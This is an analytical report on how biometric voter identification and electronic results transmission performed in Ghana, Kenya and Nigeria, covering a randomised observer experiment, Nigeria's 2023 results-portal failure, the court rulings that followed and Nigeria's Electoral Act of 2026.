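The African Union's observers, who visited 246 polling stations, thought the problems were not deliberate, but Golden and colleagues suspect that some were. Their evidence comes from 60 constituencies in four of Ghana's ten regions, all in the south. They chose the constituencies at random within groups, so that the sample included close contests and party strongholds, in towns and in the countryside. They sampled 30% of the polling stations in each constituency and decided at random which would have a CODEO observer. Observers went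 to 1,292 stations, and about 1,000 others served as controls. Nobody announced beforehand which stations would have observers, and each observer stayed at one station all day.

Machines broke down at 17% of the stations with an observer and 35% of those without. Because observers were assigned at random, the two groups of stations should otherwise have been alike, and surveys of people living nearby found similar past voting, poverty and education. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an observer's presence made a breakdown less likely, by an estimated 18 percentage points.

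That estimate is probably too high, because observers at one station can affect what happens at another. The researchers varied the share of sampled stations with observers, from 30% in some constituencies to 80% in others. Machines at unobserved stations broke down more often where more stations had observers, possibly because people who wanted to disable a machine moved to a station where nobody was watching. When Golden and colleagues used only the unobserved stations in the 30% constituencies for comparison, they estimated a reduction of 11 points. The margin of error runs from about 2 to 21 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

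Breakdowns were measured differently at observed and unobserved stations, a problem that random assignment cannot fix. At observed stations, trained observers recorded breakdowns as they happened. At the others, fieldworkers arrived after the polls closed and, where possible, asked an agent from each of the two main parties whether the machine had failed at any point. The researchers chose this method because having someone there all day would have turned the control stations into observed ones. But party agents may count a brief freeze or a rejected finger as a failure when a trained observer would not, and an agent whose party is losing may have a reason to complain.

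Golden and colleagues reply that they would expect observers to notice more faults than agents recalling a long day, and observers did report more problems of other kinds, such as late opening and missing materials. They also dropped stations where the two agents contradicted each other. When they further dropped those where only one person had answered, the difference shrank only slightly, to 16 points. These checks make partisan exaggeration a less likely explanation, since rival agents would have had to exaggerate in the same way. But both agents could still have used a looser definition of failure than the observers did.

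Even if the effect is real, it could reflect either sabotage or carelessness. CODEO forbade its observers to touch the equipment, so they must have changed what other people did. Golden and colleagues suggest that party agents stole spare batteries or left machines in the sun at stations without an observer. Alternatively, staff may have taken more care when someone was watching, for instance by changing the batteries on time. Breakdowns were more common in close contests (28%) than in strongholds (20%), which fits sabotage better than carelessness. But close contests were not randomly assigned, and such places may differ from strongholds in other ways.

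### Breakdowns and ballot stuffing

It is harder to tell whether the breakdowns led to fraud. Golden and colleagues counted a ballot box as stuffed if it contained more ballots than the number of people who had voted. About 3% of stations with working machines had a stuffed box, whether or not an observer was present. Where the machine had broken down, the share was about 5% with an observer and 12% without.

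These figures are correlations, because the breakdowns were not randomly assigned. A badly run polling station might have both a dead machine and a muddled count. If staff relied on the machine for the number of voters, losing its count after a reset could also make a ballot box appear to contain too many ballots when there was no fraud. That would not by itself explain the higher figure at unobserved stations, but the gap between 5% and 12% is uncertain. In a stricter version of the analysis, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the effects of a breakdown at observed and unobserved stations.

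Their other evidence is mixed. At unobserved stations, breakdowns had almost no relationship with overvoting (more votes than registered voters), although one would expect overvoting if broken machines let people vote repeatedly. Hanson's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, which summarises related results from the same experiment, reports that parties moved fraud to unobserved stations mainly in their strongholds. The extra breakdowns at unobserved stations appeared mainly in close contests. If parties had been disabling machines to move their fraud, the fraud and the breakdowns should have been concentrated in the same places.

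The paper is also unfinished. The December 2021 version still contains notes in which one author asks another to verify numbers, and it gives the overall breakdown rate as 25% in one place and 23.4% in another. Golden's web page for the paper, updated in August 2022, lists no journal. The main result has at least not changed since a 2014 conference paper, *Patterns of Breakdowns in Biometric Identification Machines in a National Election*, which also reported fewer breakdowns where observers were present. *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (Asunka, Brierley and colleagues, 2017), a journal article from the same experiment, gives some further support. It found that observers reduced fraud and violence at the stations they monitored, though this does not test what happened to the machines.

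If Golden and colleagues are right about the observers, the machines worked best where people were already guarding against fraud. CODEO had enough observers for only about 4,500 of Ghana's 26,000 polling stations. That makes it risky to pay for machines by cutting the number of observers, as donors may have done in Kenya.

### Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya's identification kits did worse in 2013 than Ghana's machines had a few months earlier, breaking down in over half of polling stations. Many of those stations were in schools without electricity, where flat batteries were predictable. Where the kits failed, Kenyans voted from the printed register. This spared them the wait that Ghanaians had endured, but the kits then offered little protection against impersonation.

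The equipment later became more reliable. In 2022 Kenya's commission said that about 200 of its more than 46,000 kits had failed, and it allowed officials to use the printed register in the affected areas. Those numbers come from the body responsible for the kits, but a failure on the scale of 2013 would have been hard to hide from observers and party agents.

In 2015, Nigeria's card readers first confirmed that a voter's card was genuine, then compared the voter's finger with the fingerprint data stored on the card. The first check worked much more often than the second. President Goodluck Jonathan, who was standing for re-election, was among the people whose fingerprints the readers failed to recognise. During voting, the electoral commission allowed officials to identify voters by hand where the readers failed, a concession much like the one Ghana had refused in 2012. Voters still needed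 a genuine card, so forgery remained difficult. But a card check alone cannot show that the card belongs to the person holding it, and the fingerprint check was supposed to stop abuses such as buying or borrowing cards.

For the 2023 election Nigeria replaced the readers with the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System, a portable device that could check a voter's face if the fingerprint failed. It identified voters more reliably than the readers had, although some machines malfunctioned and many polling stations opened late. Officials also used the device to photograph results forms and upload them, and the upload was the most damaging failure that year. Voters whom the device had correctly identified could therefore still have good reason to doubt the published result.

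### Ghana's later elections

Ghana's machines gave far less trouble in 2016. The commission had upgraded them in 2014 to warn when the batteries were running low. This removed one cause of failure but could not prevent the theft of spare batteries. Golden and colleagues conclude that the fraud associated with breakdowns in 2012 did not recur, but they give no data on later elections to support this.

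The commission bought new equipment for the 2020 election. Neurotechnology, one of the suppliers, said its system had helped remove almost 15,000 duplicate registrations (Biometric Update, *Biometrics use in Ghana elections matures*, 2024). Critics later accused the commission of wasting money on biometric devices. The commission replied that refurbishing the old devices, as its previous leadership had planned, would have lost the country more than US$50 million.

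By 2024, voters whose fingerprints failed could be identified by their faces. When elderly people in Ketu North, in the Volta Region, had trouble with the fingerprint scanner, officials successfully used face matching instead. Voters in Sege, near Accra, also used face matching. Under the 2012 rule, these people could not have voted. Face matching is also a better second test than scanning another finger, because farm work that wears down fingertips does not alter a face in the same way. However, an impostor now has two tests to try and needs to pass only one.

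Biometric Update describes the system as generally successful in 2024 but gives no national breakdown rate to compare with the 19% recorded in 2012. Voters still faced long delays where devices failed.

Before the 2024 election, the commission also discovered that somebody had transferred voters from three polling stations to others without the voters appearing in person, which the regulations required. It responded by adding liveness detection, which checks that the machine is scanning a living person rather than, for example, a photograph.

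## Sending and publishing results electronically: Kenya in 2013 and Nigeria in 2023

After officials count the ballots, the results still have to reach the capital. In Nigeria, the signed form goes to a ward centre, where an official adds its figures to those from nearby polling stations. The totals then pass through local government and state centres to the national centre in Abuja. At each stage someone copies figures onto a new form, and by then most of the people who watched the count have gone home. An official who changes one figure can quickly alter more votes than a group of impostors could cast in a day.

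Sending results electronically guards against this kind of alteration because a copy of the result leaves the polling station before the paper form does.

### Typed figures and photographs

Staff can send typed figures, a photograph of the signed form, or both, as Kenya attempted in 2017. Typed figures are quick to send, and a computer can add them at once. But nothing about a number in a database proves where it came from. If the presiding officer mistypes it, a software error changes it, or someone with access to the database edits it, the wrong number will look just like a correct one.

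A photograph of a results form shows the handwriting and signatures, so a cheat has to forge the whole form. But people must read thousands of photographs and type in the figures before anyone can check a national total. According to Cheeseman and colleagues, Michael Yard of IFES distinguishes technology that makes elections more efficient from technology that makes them more transparent, and thinks that in practice efficiency usually comes first. Photographs mainly serve transparency, unlike typed figures, which mainly serve efficiency.

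If a station records 200 votes for a candidate but a ward official enters 500, the published forms will add up to 300 votes fewer than the declared total, and checking the ward's forms will reveal the discrepancy. But if the presiding officer writes 500 on the original form, the photograph will show the same false figure. Only people who saw the count, or an impossible figure such as more votes than voters, can reveal this fraud.

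### Kenya's server in 2013

In Kenya's 2013 election, presiding officers typed their results into mobile phones, and running totals appeared on television. The commission had not properly tested the system, and by the day after the vote the totals included more than 300,000 rejected ballots. The commission later blamed a programming error that had multiplied rejected ballots by eight. The mistake mattered because Uhuru Kenyatta needed more than half the vote to avoid a second round, and including rejected ballots in the total would lower every candidate's share. Viewers could see the figure was odd, but they had no published forms to check it against.

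Then the server failed, so the commission gave up on electronic results and waited for officials to bring the paper forms to Nairobi. Kenyatta passed the 50% mark by only about 8,000 votes.

### What Nigeria's commission promised

Nigeria's electoral commission, INEC, chose to send results as photographs. INEC's *Report of the 2023 General Election* (2024) describes the procedure. After signing form EC8A, the presiding officer gives copies to the party agents and security staff, and puts up a poster of the figures, known as "the people's result", at the polling station. The officer then photographs the form with the voter identification device, the BVAS, which sends the photograph over the mobile network to a public website, the INEC Results Viewing portal (IReV). If the BVAS has no connection, it queues the photograph. Meanwhile, the paper form goes to the ward centre.

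INEC first used the portal in August 2020, for a by-election in Nasarawa State, and then in 105 other elections, none of which covered more than one state. Nigeria's 2022 electoral law allowed INEC to transmit results electronically but left the method to the commission. INEC's own regulations required presiding officers to upload the form once they had finished the count. According to *Dashed Hopes?*, a report by Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civil society group that observes elections, INEC assured voters in its public campaigns that this would happen in real time. INEC's chair, Yakubu, also said in *Improvements in Election Results Management in Nigeria* (2023) that the BVAS would send the image "for collation", meaning that officials would use it when adding up the results.

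Some politicians doubted the new technology. Bola Tinubu, the ruling party's presidential candidate, said at a British think tank that it was making him lose confidence in the voting system, the newspaper Peoples Gazette reported. INEC refused to drop the technology. In a lecture at Chatham House, a London think tank, INEC (2023) said that political actors often attack election technology to undermine the process, and that it had chosen its system early so it could deal with any problems.

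The preparations were less thorough than this implied. INEC tested the devices in January 2023 and held a public rehearsal on 4 February, three weeks before the vote, at 436 of its 176,846 polling stations. INEC's account of the rehearsal is mostly about how quickly the devices identified voters. Yiaga Africa also watched staff upload mock results and found internet or server problems at some stations. Observers and others asked INEC to publish a report on the tests and what it had fixed, but it did not.

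### Election night

On 25 February 2023 Nigerians voted for a president, 109 senators and 360 members of the House of Representatives. Presiding officers began uploading forms at about 4 pm. INEC says it soon heard that the legislative results were uploading successfully but the presidential ones were not, although staff were sending both from the same devices.

INEC traces the problem to how it had set up the contests. The portal's software sorted photographs into folders by state. Each of the 469 legislative contests belonged to a state, so the software could create the right folder. The presidential contest covered the whole country, and INEC had not linked it to any state. When a photograph of a presidential form arrived, the software could not create a folder for it and returned a server error.

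INEC's technicians wrote an urgent software fix, and the first presidential form was uploaded at 8:55 pm. By then a long queue of photographs was slowing the system down. Some presiding officers had also left their polling stations and switched off their devices, or had travelled out of network coverage. INEC had to ask them to switch the devices back on.

People outside the commission saw the first forms later than INEC's account suggests. Yiaga Africa could find no presidential results on the portal at 10 pm. A joint observer mission from two American organisations, the International Republican Institute and the National Democratic Institute, reported that the first forms arrived after 10 pm (IRI/NDI, 2023). INEC and the observers could both be right if the server accepted a form an hour before the public page displayed it, but only INEC could confirm the earlier time.

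By nine the next morning the portal held 25,503 presidential results, about 14% of the total. When INEC declared Tinubu the winner early on 1 March, 73% of the results were online, according to Yiaga Africa. The opposition parties had already walked out of the national centre, partly because officials were adding up the results before all the forms were on the portal.

### How the explanation changed

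INEC did not explain the failure publicly until the day after the vote. In *2023 Polls*, Okoye (2023), the national commissioner responsible for information, blamed "technical hitches" in scaling up a portal built for state elections to handle a national one. He ruled out intrusion and sabotage, promised that nobody could tamper with the results, and took full responsibility on the commission's behalf.

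The statement left out the most important fact, which is that, by INEC's later account, its technicians had already found and repaired the faulty setup the previous evening. Okoye described the portal only as "slow and unsteady", which suggests an overloaded server. Overloading would not explain why the legislative results uploaded successfully and the presidential ones failed. Okoye's phrase "scaling up" could loosely describe moving from contests within one state to a contest covering all of them, but readers could not have guessed that meaning.

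INEC's credibility then suffered further. IRI/NDI reported that INEC had kept presidential results on a second portal before posting them on IReV. The commission first denied that this portal existed, then blamed technical glitches for its use, and later blamed cyber-attacks. The observers accepted that INEC might have had a legitimate reason for using a second portal, but thought its changing explanations fed suspicion of deliberate wrongdoing.

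TheCable's *‘HTTP server error’* reported that the detailed account of the missing link to a state appeared on the first anniversary of the election. By then the courts had upheld Tinubu's victory. In its account of the failure, INEC mentions the danger of cyber-attacks but does not say that one occurred or explain the second portal.

### Error, poor preparation or sabotage

The configuration error is the best explanation for the first few hours. It explains the most puzzling fact, that one contest failed while two others worked on the same devices and network. It also explains why more than a hundred earlier elections had not exposed the fault, because none had a nationwide constituency. However, INEC was explaining its own failure, a year late, and offered no server logs or findings from an outside engineer. INEC says it imposed strict security and audit controls while its staff repaired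 the system. Those controls should have produced records that an independent examiner could check.

INEC also says the fault was "difficult to anticipate", which is hard to accept. If its account is right, every presidential form sent to the portal would have failed, so one trial upload on the final setup would have revealed the problem. The presidential contest was also the obvious one to test, because it was the one the portal had never handled.

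Poor preparation is therefore compatible with a configuration error, and probably explains why INEC did not catch it. IRI/NDI noted that INEC had never tested the portal on a national scale, and considered many of the election's failures foreseeable. CDD West Africa's *Still on the 2023 Technical Glitches*, an essay by the election consultant Agathus Chibuike Mgbeahuruike, blames the people managing the technology rather than the technology itself, and criticises inadequate testing, training and contingency planning. He also cites power cuts and weak internet connections, which may have delayed uploads in many places. IRI/NDI observers likewise met staff who struggled to send all three results and blamed the network. But a weak connection would not stop only the presidential form from uploading across the whole country.

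Many voters suspected sabotage. African Arguments' *Did Nigeria's election tech fail or was it sabotaged?* describes the experience of Victor Madu, a 25-year-old student in Lagos who had persuaded friends and neighbours to vote. When officials at his polling station said they could not upload the result, he and his friends offered their phones' internet connections, but the upload still failed. He found the same problem at other stations nearby. A configuration error at INEC's end would have looked exactly like this to people at a polling station.

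Two days later, Madu found that the portal showed a form from Nasarawa State, about 700 kilometres away, for one station in his area. By Wednesday, after INEC had declared the winner, the correct form had replaced it. Voters shared hundreds of similar cases on social media, according to African Arguments. A hurried repair to the software that sorted forms by state might have put some in the wrong place, but INEC did not discuss misplaced forms in its account of the failure.

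Yiaga Africa also found that, from about 7 pm on election day, the main portal redirected visitors to the address INEC had used for the rehearsal. It found that about 40% of the files were not in the format INEC had announced, and that most had apparently come from phones, tablets or other devices rather than the BVAS. If so, the portal is weaker evidence, because a photograph taken on another device is harder to tie to a particular polling station and time. But Yiaga Africa does not explain how it identified the devices, and staff might have used their own phones simply to get the forms online. The group concluded that it was "unclear" whether the delay was accidental or deliberate.

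None of this is direct evidence of sabotage. Whether or not somebody caused the delay to make cheating easier, it gave officials at the tallying centres a few days in which they could change totals without the public seeing the original forms. But INEC went on to publish most of those forms, and they later exposed a false total.

Observers could not tell whether the upload failure was a mistake or sabotage, because they were watching polling stations, tallying centres and a public website. To find out, someone would have to examine the server's logs and the record of who had changed its settings, and when. The European Union's observation mission, EU EOM, reported that uploading "did not work as expected", which describes the failure but not its cause. IRI/NDI complained that a lack of primary information had limited its analysis. IRI/NDI and Yiaga Africa called for an independent review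 of the election.

The voting devices might have held useful evidence too, but INEC needed to reset them for the state elections due two weeks later. Civil society groups worried that the reset would erase the data. INEC said it would copy the records of voters' identity checks to another server, and a court allowed the reset.

### Missing and unreadable forms

Some of the forms that reached the portal could not be read. The day after the vote, Peoples Gazette's *INEC uploads 11% of results in 24 hours* (2023) described a website full of fuzzy, illegible sheets. IRI/NDI found that a "significant percentage" of the results were unreadable, but gave no figure. In some places, counting ran into the night and staff filled in the forms by the light of their phones. For about one station in six, Yiaga Africa's data do not show that the presiding officer photographed the presidential form with the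 BVAS.

Other forms never appeared on the portal. INEC's 2024 report lists 167,443 presidential results there, or 94.68% of polling stations, ranging from 83.5% in Anambra to 100% in Ekiti. Not counting the 240 stations with no registered voters, 9,163 results were missing. IRI/NDI had counted the same number missing on 31 May 2023, so either INEC added nothing after that date or its report used old figures.

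Some results were missing because violence or other problems had prevented a vote, but INEC did not publish a list of these stations, so the public could not tell a cancelled vote from a missing form. The list was also needed to determine whether a new vote was required. According to IRI/NDI, Nigeria's rules would require one in the cancelled stations if their voters had collected more voter cards than the winner's margin of about 1.8 million votes. At the national average of 529 registered voters per station, the 9,163 stations would have had about 4.8 million registered voters. At the national turnout of 27%, however, those voters would have cast only about 1.3 million votes, too few to change the winner.

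Checking the national total also took a lot of work. The portal offered more than 170,000 separate files with no spreadsheet of the figures, and for several days visitors needed a login and password. Yiaga Africa trained 1,561 people to monitor the portal and download the results, which few parties or newspapers could do. INEC had also promised to publish the number of voters identified by each device, which would have helped people spot stuffed ballot boxes, but IRI/NDI could not find those figures on the portal.

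### What the forms showed in Rivers

The most serious discrepancy was in Rivers State, in the south. INEC declared that Tinubu had won there with 231,591 votes to 175,071 for Peter Obi of the Labour Party. News organisations and civil society groups added up the votes on the portal's forms and found that Obi had won by about 100,000, according to TheCable. Correcting the result would not have changed the national winner, since Obi finished about 2.7 million votes behind Tinubu.

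Yiaga Africa reached a similar conclusion about Rivers from a sample of polling stations. It also found that officials had altered the totals in Imo State, which Obi won by a large margin on either set of figures. It then searched the portal for the forms from its sampled stations in the two states and found about half, all of which matched what its observers had recorded at the count. The figures must therefore have changed after they left the polling stations. IRI/NDI observers saw somebody at a ward centre in Rivers manipulate the tally forms to one candidate's disadvantage.

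The photographs thus served the purpose INEC had introduced them for, but too late to keep the false total out of the official result. On the morning of the declaration, only 63% of the forms from Rivers were online. Yiaga Africa also reported that officials at many tallying centres failed to compare the paper forms with the uploaded ones. The portal held only polling-station forms, not the totals from wards, local governments or states, so anyone who wanted to find where a figure had changed had to collect those totals elsewhere.

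### INEC's reply: the parties had copies

INEC maintains that the failure "did not affect the credibility of the election". It argues that party agents and security staff had received copies of the forms, and that voters could read the results at the polling stations, so people could easily compare these with the photographs when they appeared.

This is a reasonable argument about the count itself. Nobody could secretly rewrite a form if rival agents had kept legible copies, and a party with agents everywhere could calculate the national result without the portal. But the EU's observers found that staff had not posted the results publicly at most of the polling stations they visited. IRI/NDI saw agents from all the main parties, most visibly those of Tinubu's party and the People's Democratic Party. Obi's newer party was less able to rely on its own copies.

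INEC's reply also changes what the portal was for. Party agents had copies before the portal existed. INEC had introduced it so that voters could see the results without depending on a party, and had cited this openness as a reason to trust the election. Peoples Gazette reported that Leena Hoffmann of Chatham House concluded that INEC had failed to follow its own statements and guidelines on real-time uploads. INEC could fairly defend the result with other evidence, but it could no longer cite the portal as a check that had worked on election night.

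### The portal in state elections

The portal worked much better three weeks later, when 28 states elected governors. IRI/NDI counted 75,159 results online by 10 pm on 18 March, or 42.6%, and about 61% by 8:30 am the next day. Some staff still had network problems. Yiaga Africa found that, even with the forms online, officials at a significant number of tallying centres did not compare them with the paper copies.

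In November 2023 INEC suspended voting in parts of Kogi State after reports that officials had filled in results forms before the voting. Faster uploads would not have solved this problem, because a clear photograph of such a form, uploaded on time, would only have made a false result look more convincing.

INEC says it has since made the portal more resilient and added quality checks before each election. The state elections held up to 2026 cannot show whether it has fixed the fault that stopped the presidential results, because every contest in them belongs to a single state. The 2027 presidential election will be the first real test.

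## What the law says when the technology fails

If Nigeria's results portal fails again in the presidential election of 16 January 2027, officials will fall back on the paper forms, and the losing candidates will probably go to court. The judges will give more weight to what the law required, and what it let officials do after the equipment failed, than to what INEC told voters about the portal.

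An act of parliament can require an election commission to use a technology. If officials then fail to use it, a candidate challenging the result can argue that they broke election law. The commission can also put the requirement in its own guidelines for polling staff, which it can change without parliament's approval. Or it can promise to use the technology in a speech or advertisement, without any legal text requiring it. Voters can seldom tell which of these they are relying on, because a promise to upload every result sounds equally firm in each case.

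### Kenya: a discretion, then a duty

After Kenya's equipment broke down in 2013, Raila Odinga and two civil society activists asked the Supreme Court to annul Uhuru Kenyatta's victory. They argued that the Elections Act and its regulations made electronic transmission compulsory. Odinga's lawyers also argued that the commission had promised the public that biometric registration would guarantee a credible election and prevent fraud. The commission's chairman replied in a sworn statement that this technology was only "an additional layer of efficiency and integrity" on top of the manual registration the law required.

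In *Odinga & 5 others v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2013), the Supreme Court of Kenya upheld the result. The judges said that election technology is "rarely perfect" and compared it to television replays in football, which help referees but do not replace them. They held that the law left the commission to decide what technology was appropriate. In their view, the commission had "no option" but to return to paper once the transmission system had crashed.

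That was surely right on the night of the crash, but the judges also found that the commission had helped cause the emergency. Its head of technology said the commissioners' squabbles over the purchase had left too little time to test the equipment. The court recommended a criminal investigation of the procurement but did not count the commission's neglect against the result. The petitioners had little proof that anyone had altered the totals. They pointed to a suspiciously steady gap between the two candidates in the electronic count, and raised mismatches between results forms only late in the case.

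The paper system also had a weakness, because the commission's ultimate record of who had registered was a handwritten "Green Book" with no backup copy. The judges told the commission to fix this urgently.

Parliament then removed this discretion with a 2016 amendment that required the commission to transmit presidential results electronically from polling stations and publish the forms online. Kenya's Court of Appeal, quoted in *Adjudicating Presidential Election Disputes in Africa* (Kaaba and Fagbayibo, 2021), said electronic transmission was meant to end the need for officials from 290 constituencies to carry paper results to Nairobi, and to reduce their chances of tampering with the results.

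In January 2017, over the opposition's protests, the governing party's majority added section 44A, which required the commission to set up a "complementary mechanism" for identifying voters and transmitting results. The government argued that machines would fail in areas without electricity or network coverage, and that a law with no fallback could stop people there from voting. The opposition expected officials to abandon the machines on a pretext and then cast votes in the names of dead people. It sued, arguing that the backup had to be electronic too. The High Court rejected that reading in July, and the Court of Appeal did the same a few days before the August vote.

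Kenyan law required electronic transmission of results but also permitted a paper fallback. The Supreme Court still counted the electoral commission's failure to follow the transmission requirement among its reasons for annulling the 2017 presidential election. Parliament responded by amending the law so that a failure to transmit results electronically would not invalidate a result declared at the polling station. The High Court struck down parts of the amending law in 2018.

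### Ghana: a strict rule reaches the court

Ghana's rule of "no verification, no vote" had more legal force in 2012 than anything Kenya had a few months later. The electoral commission had written it into regulations and laid them before parliament, which made it law rather than an instruction to staff. When John Mahama won, his rival Nana Akufo-Addo asked the Supreme Court to cancel the votes at thousands of polling stations, arguing in part that people had voted at many of them without a fingerprint check.

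His evidence came from the pink sheets. Each had a space for the number of people who had voted without the verification machine, and many presiding officers had written a figure in it. Akufo-Addo's side treated these figures as an admission by the commission. The commission replied that it had designed the space for a small group of voters who were to be exempt from verification because it had lost their fingerprint data. The parties had objected to this exemption after the forms went to print, so the commission told presiding officers to leave the space blank. It said those who filled it in had made a mistake.

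The judges rejected the claim by five to four, divided largely over how to read the forms. The majority believed the commission's explanation and gave weight to the fact that party agents had not complained at the polling stations about unverified voters. The minority accepted the figures as written and would have ordered new voting at the stations concerned.

A court that cancels a polling station's result also cancels the votes of everyone the machine did verify, because nobody can tell which ballots in the box came from unverified voters. But if courts never cancel votes, officials can ignore the rule as long as they do so before anyone can stop them. And if a commission can disown what its officers wrote on a signed form, the form loses much of its value as evidence.

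### Nigeria: from card readers to the portal

Nigeria's Supreme Court took a narrower view of which rules bind an election. In 2015 a tribunal annulled the governor's election in Rivers State, relying heavily on evidence that officials had not used card readers as INEC had directed. The Supreme Court restored the winner, Nyesom Wike, the following year. It held that INEC's guidelines required the card readers but the Electoral Act still relied on the paper register, so failing to use the readers could not void the election.

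Nigeria's Electoral Act of 2022 provided for voter identification devices but not for the results portal. According to *Factsheet 2 Electronic Transmission of Result* (2026) by PLAC, a Nigerian organisation that follows legislation, the Act neither required electronic transmission from polling stations nor placed electronic results above the signed forms. The duty to upload results was in clause 38 of INEC's *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections, 2022* (2022), which rank below the Act.

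INEC nevertheless gave the electronic copy an important role when it explained the system. INEC's *Electronic Transmission Collation Of Result* (2023), a presentation from the month of the election, describes a "dual mode" in which officials would carry the signed form to the tallying centre and use the electronically transmitted result to settle any dispute there over its figures. This had a basis in the Act, which listed the transmitted result among the records that officials had to consult in a dispute. But officials could consult only the transmitted results that had arrived, and more than a quarter of the presidential forms were not on the portal when INEC declared Bola Tinubu the winner.

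Atiku Abubakar, who stood for the People's Democratic Party, and Peter Obi both challenged the result. They had a serious argument that officers who skipped the portal had broken the Act as well as the guidelines, because the Act told presiding officers to follow the procedure INEC prescribed, and INEC had prescribed the portal. The Court of Appeal, which hears presidential petitions first, dismissed both cases in September 2023, and the Supreme Court agreed in October. As PLAC summarises the rulings, a petitioner had to prove a breach of the Act, not just the guidelines, and a failure to upload did not void an election that substantially complied with the law. The Supreme Court also treated the portal as a place for the public to view results rather than part of the system for adding them up. One of its judges, John Inyang Okoro, acknowledged that the portal's failure might reduce voters'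 confidence.

The courts were applying a long-standing rule in Nigeria's election law that disobeying an instruction from the commission was not in itself a reason to overturn a result. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a commission issues hundreds of instructions and staff will break some of them at almost every polling station. But in 2023 it meant that the safeguard INEC had advertised most heavily had no more legal protection than a minor one. PLAC's *Electronic Transmission of Results In Nigeria* (2026) describes a technology that voters had heard was a "game changer" but that the law did not fully protect.

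Kaaba and Fagbayibo had identified the same problem across the continent two years earlier. Commissions often adopt technology without a matching change in the law, so judges have to decide disputes under rules written for paper-based elections. They count only two presidential elections that African courts have overturned, in Kenya in 2017 and Malawi in 2020, and argue that courts have made fraudulent victories look legitimate. This criticism is too strong for some cases, because a court can lack the evidence to annul an election, as Kenya's arguably did in 2013, and uphold it without endorsing how the commission ran it.

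### What Nigeria's 2026 Act requires

The *Electoral Act, 2026*, which President Tinubu signed on 18 February 2026, is the first Nigerian statute to require results to be uploaded. Under section 60(3), the presiding officer must sign and stamp form EC8A, then electronically transmit the results from each polling station to the IReV portal.

The same subsection then makes an exception. If transmission fails "as a result of communication failure" and becomes impossible, officials add up and declare the result from the paper form, which "shall at all times remain the primary source". Because "at all times" follows a condition, the clause is ambiguous. It could mean that the paper form takes priority only where transmission has failed, or that it always does, in which case the condition adds nothing. PLAC records an earlier Senate wording in which the form would be the primary source "in such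 a case", which fits only the narrower reading. allAfrica's *Nigeria: Landmines in Electoral Act Ahead of 2027 Polls* quotes the clause without either phrase and criticises it for creating two tracks of evidence without settling which prevails.

Senator Enyinnaya Abaribe forced a formal vote on the exception, objecting that form EC8A should not become the only basis for the result whenever the technology fails (The Guardian Nigeria, *Electoral reform crisis*). But when Tinubu signed the Act, he said that electronic transmission supports the manual process and does not replace it (Agbakwuru and Umeh, 2026, *E-transmission of poll results can't replace manual*).

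Other sections give the electronic record more weight than Tinubu's remark suggests. Before announcing a total, the official at a tallying centre must confirm that it agrees with the votes "transmitted directly from polling units". In a dispute, the official must consult the original paper result, the voter identification device, the identification data and the transmitted result. The Act does not rank these records, so it is unclear which prevails when they conflict. Its cross-references are also faulty: the provisions on checking transmitted votes refer to subsections 60(4) and 60(5), which cover announcing the result at the polling station and sending it to the next tallying centre, but not to 60(3), which covers the portal. A court could treat this as a drafting error, but a lawyer defending a declared winner could argue that the portal image is not the record the Act means.

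Experienced readers of the Act already disagree about the portal's status. *The Electoral Act 2026*, a legal analysis by Okeke, concludes that the new law overrides the Supreme Court's view and obliges tribunals to consider portal results as evidence. Ede (2026) reports in *IReV uploads different from results transmission for physical collation* that Festus Okoye, who had explained the 2023 failure on INEC's behalf, still distinguished in October between uploading results to the portal and transmitting them for collation.

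The change does help petitioners, who no longer have to rest their case on guidelines, because a presiding officer who fails to upload without a valid excuse now breaks the Act. But under section 139, the election still stands if officials conducted it substantially in line with the Act's principles and the breach did not substantially affect the result. An officer who wilfully breaks section 60 risks a fine of at least 500,000 naira, at least six months in prison, or both.

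Okeke mainly criticises the Act for not defining "communication failure". The phrase might cover a missing network, an overloaded server, a broken device or deliberate interference. It is unclear whether it would cover what happened in 2023, when the devices could reach INEC's server but the server rejected the presidential forms. Presiding officers do not have to record what went wrong, and nobody has to verify it. A candidate who suspects a false excuse must therefore prove that the network was working at that polling station that evening. The Act also sets no deadline for the upload, so an officer can comply hours after everyone who watched the count has gone home.

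*INEC reveals what happens to election results uploaded offline* (Agbo, 2026) reports that INEC's newer device stores a form captured without a connection and sends it automatically once it finds one on the way to the ward centre. INEC added this feature after people held some of its officials hostage over network problems in 2023. It makes a permanent communication failure much less likely, so officers have less excuse for never uploading. But if the ward official starts adding up the paper forms before the stored images reach the portal, the public again has nothing to compare the paper forms with.

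Officials must also type the figures into an electronic version of form EC8A, and the device blocks the upload if the figures do not match the paper form, as allAfrica's *Nigeria: 2027 Polls - INEC to Deploy Electronic Checks to Prevent Result Manipulation* (2026) reported in November. The check could catch innocent typing errors, but it also lets transmission fail for reasons unrelated to communication, and the exception in section 60(3) does not obviously cover such failures.

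Okeke wanted INEC to fill the gaps through regulations, but they came late. Kwen reported that Yiaga Africa's director, Samson Itodo, was still asking where they were 25 days before the governor's election in Ekiti State. After INEC's *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections* (2026) appeared, civil society groups, including members of the European Union's democracy programme in Nigeria, objected that INEC would validate results out of public view before publishing them and that the electronic form would add another version of each result. Their joint statement, published by EU-SDGN, asked how officials would resolve differences between the versions. In *Clarify Results Transmission Before 2027, Osun Gov'ship Polls, Yiaga Africa Tells INEC*, Elijah (2026) reports that Itodo also urged INEC to state which record prevails and said it could do so without a change to the law.

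### Strict rules and loose rules

The Act lets officials return to paper when transmission fails, but it is much stricter about identifying voters. Under section 47(3), if an identification device breaks down and no replacement arrives, the commission must cancel the election at that polling station. It must hold another within 24 hours if it is satisfied that the station's result will substantially affect the overall outcome. Tinubu won by about 1.8 million votes, so hardly any single station could meet that test in a presidential election. Voters at a cancelled station might therefore lose their votes. The commission would also have to judge the station's importance within a day, probably before it knew the national result.

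The case for a strict rule is that people will use any exception they control. A party that plans to stuff ballot boxes wants the fingerprint machine to fail, and an official who plans to change the totals wants the upload to fail. If failure brings back the old procedure, the safeguard protects the election only where nobody wanted to cheat. A strict rule also presses the commission to test its equipment and buy spares, since it cannot quietly fall back on paper.

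However, a strict rule penalizes voters for failures that are not their fault, such as Ghanaians whose worn fingerprints the machines rejected in 2012 or Nigerian villagers without mobile coverage. It can also reward sabotage. If a machine failure cancels the vote, a party can break machines in its opponent's strongholds, which may be easier than stuffing ballot boxes in its own. Kenya's 2013 election also supports having some kind of fallback. If the law had made electronic results the only valid ones, the server crash could have left the country without a lawful president, five years after a disputed result had led to more than a thousand deaths.

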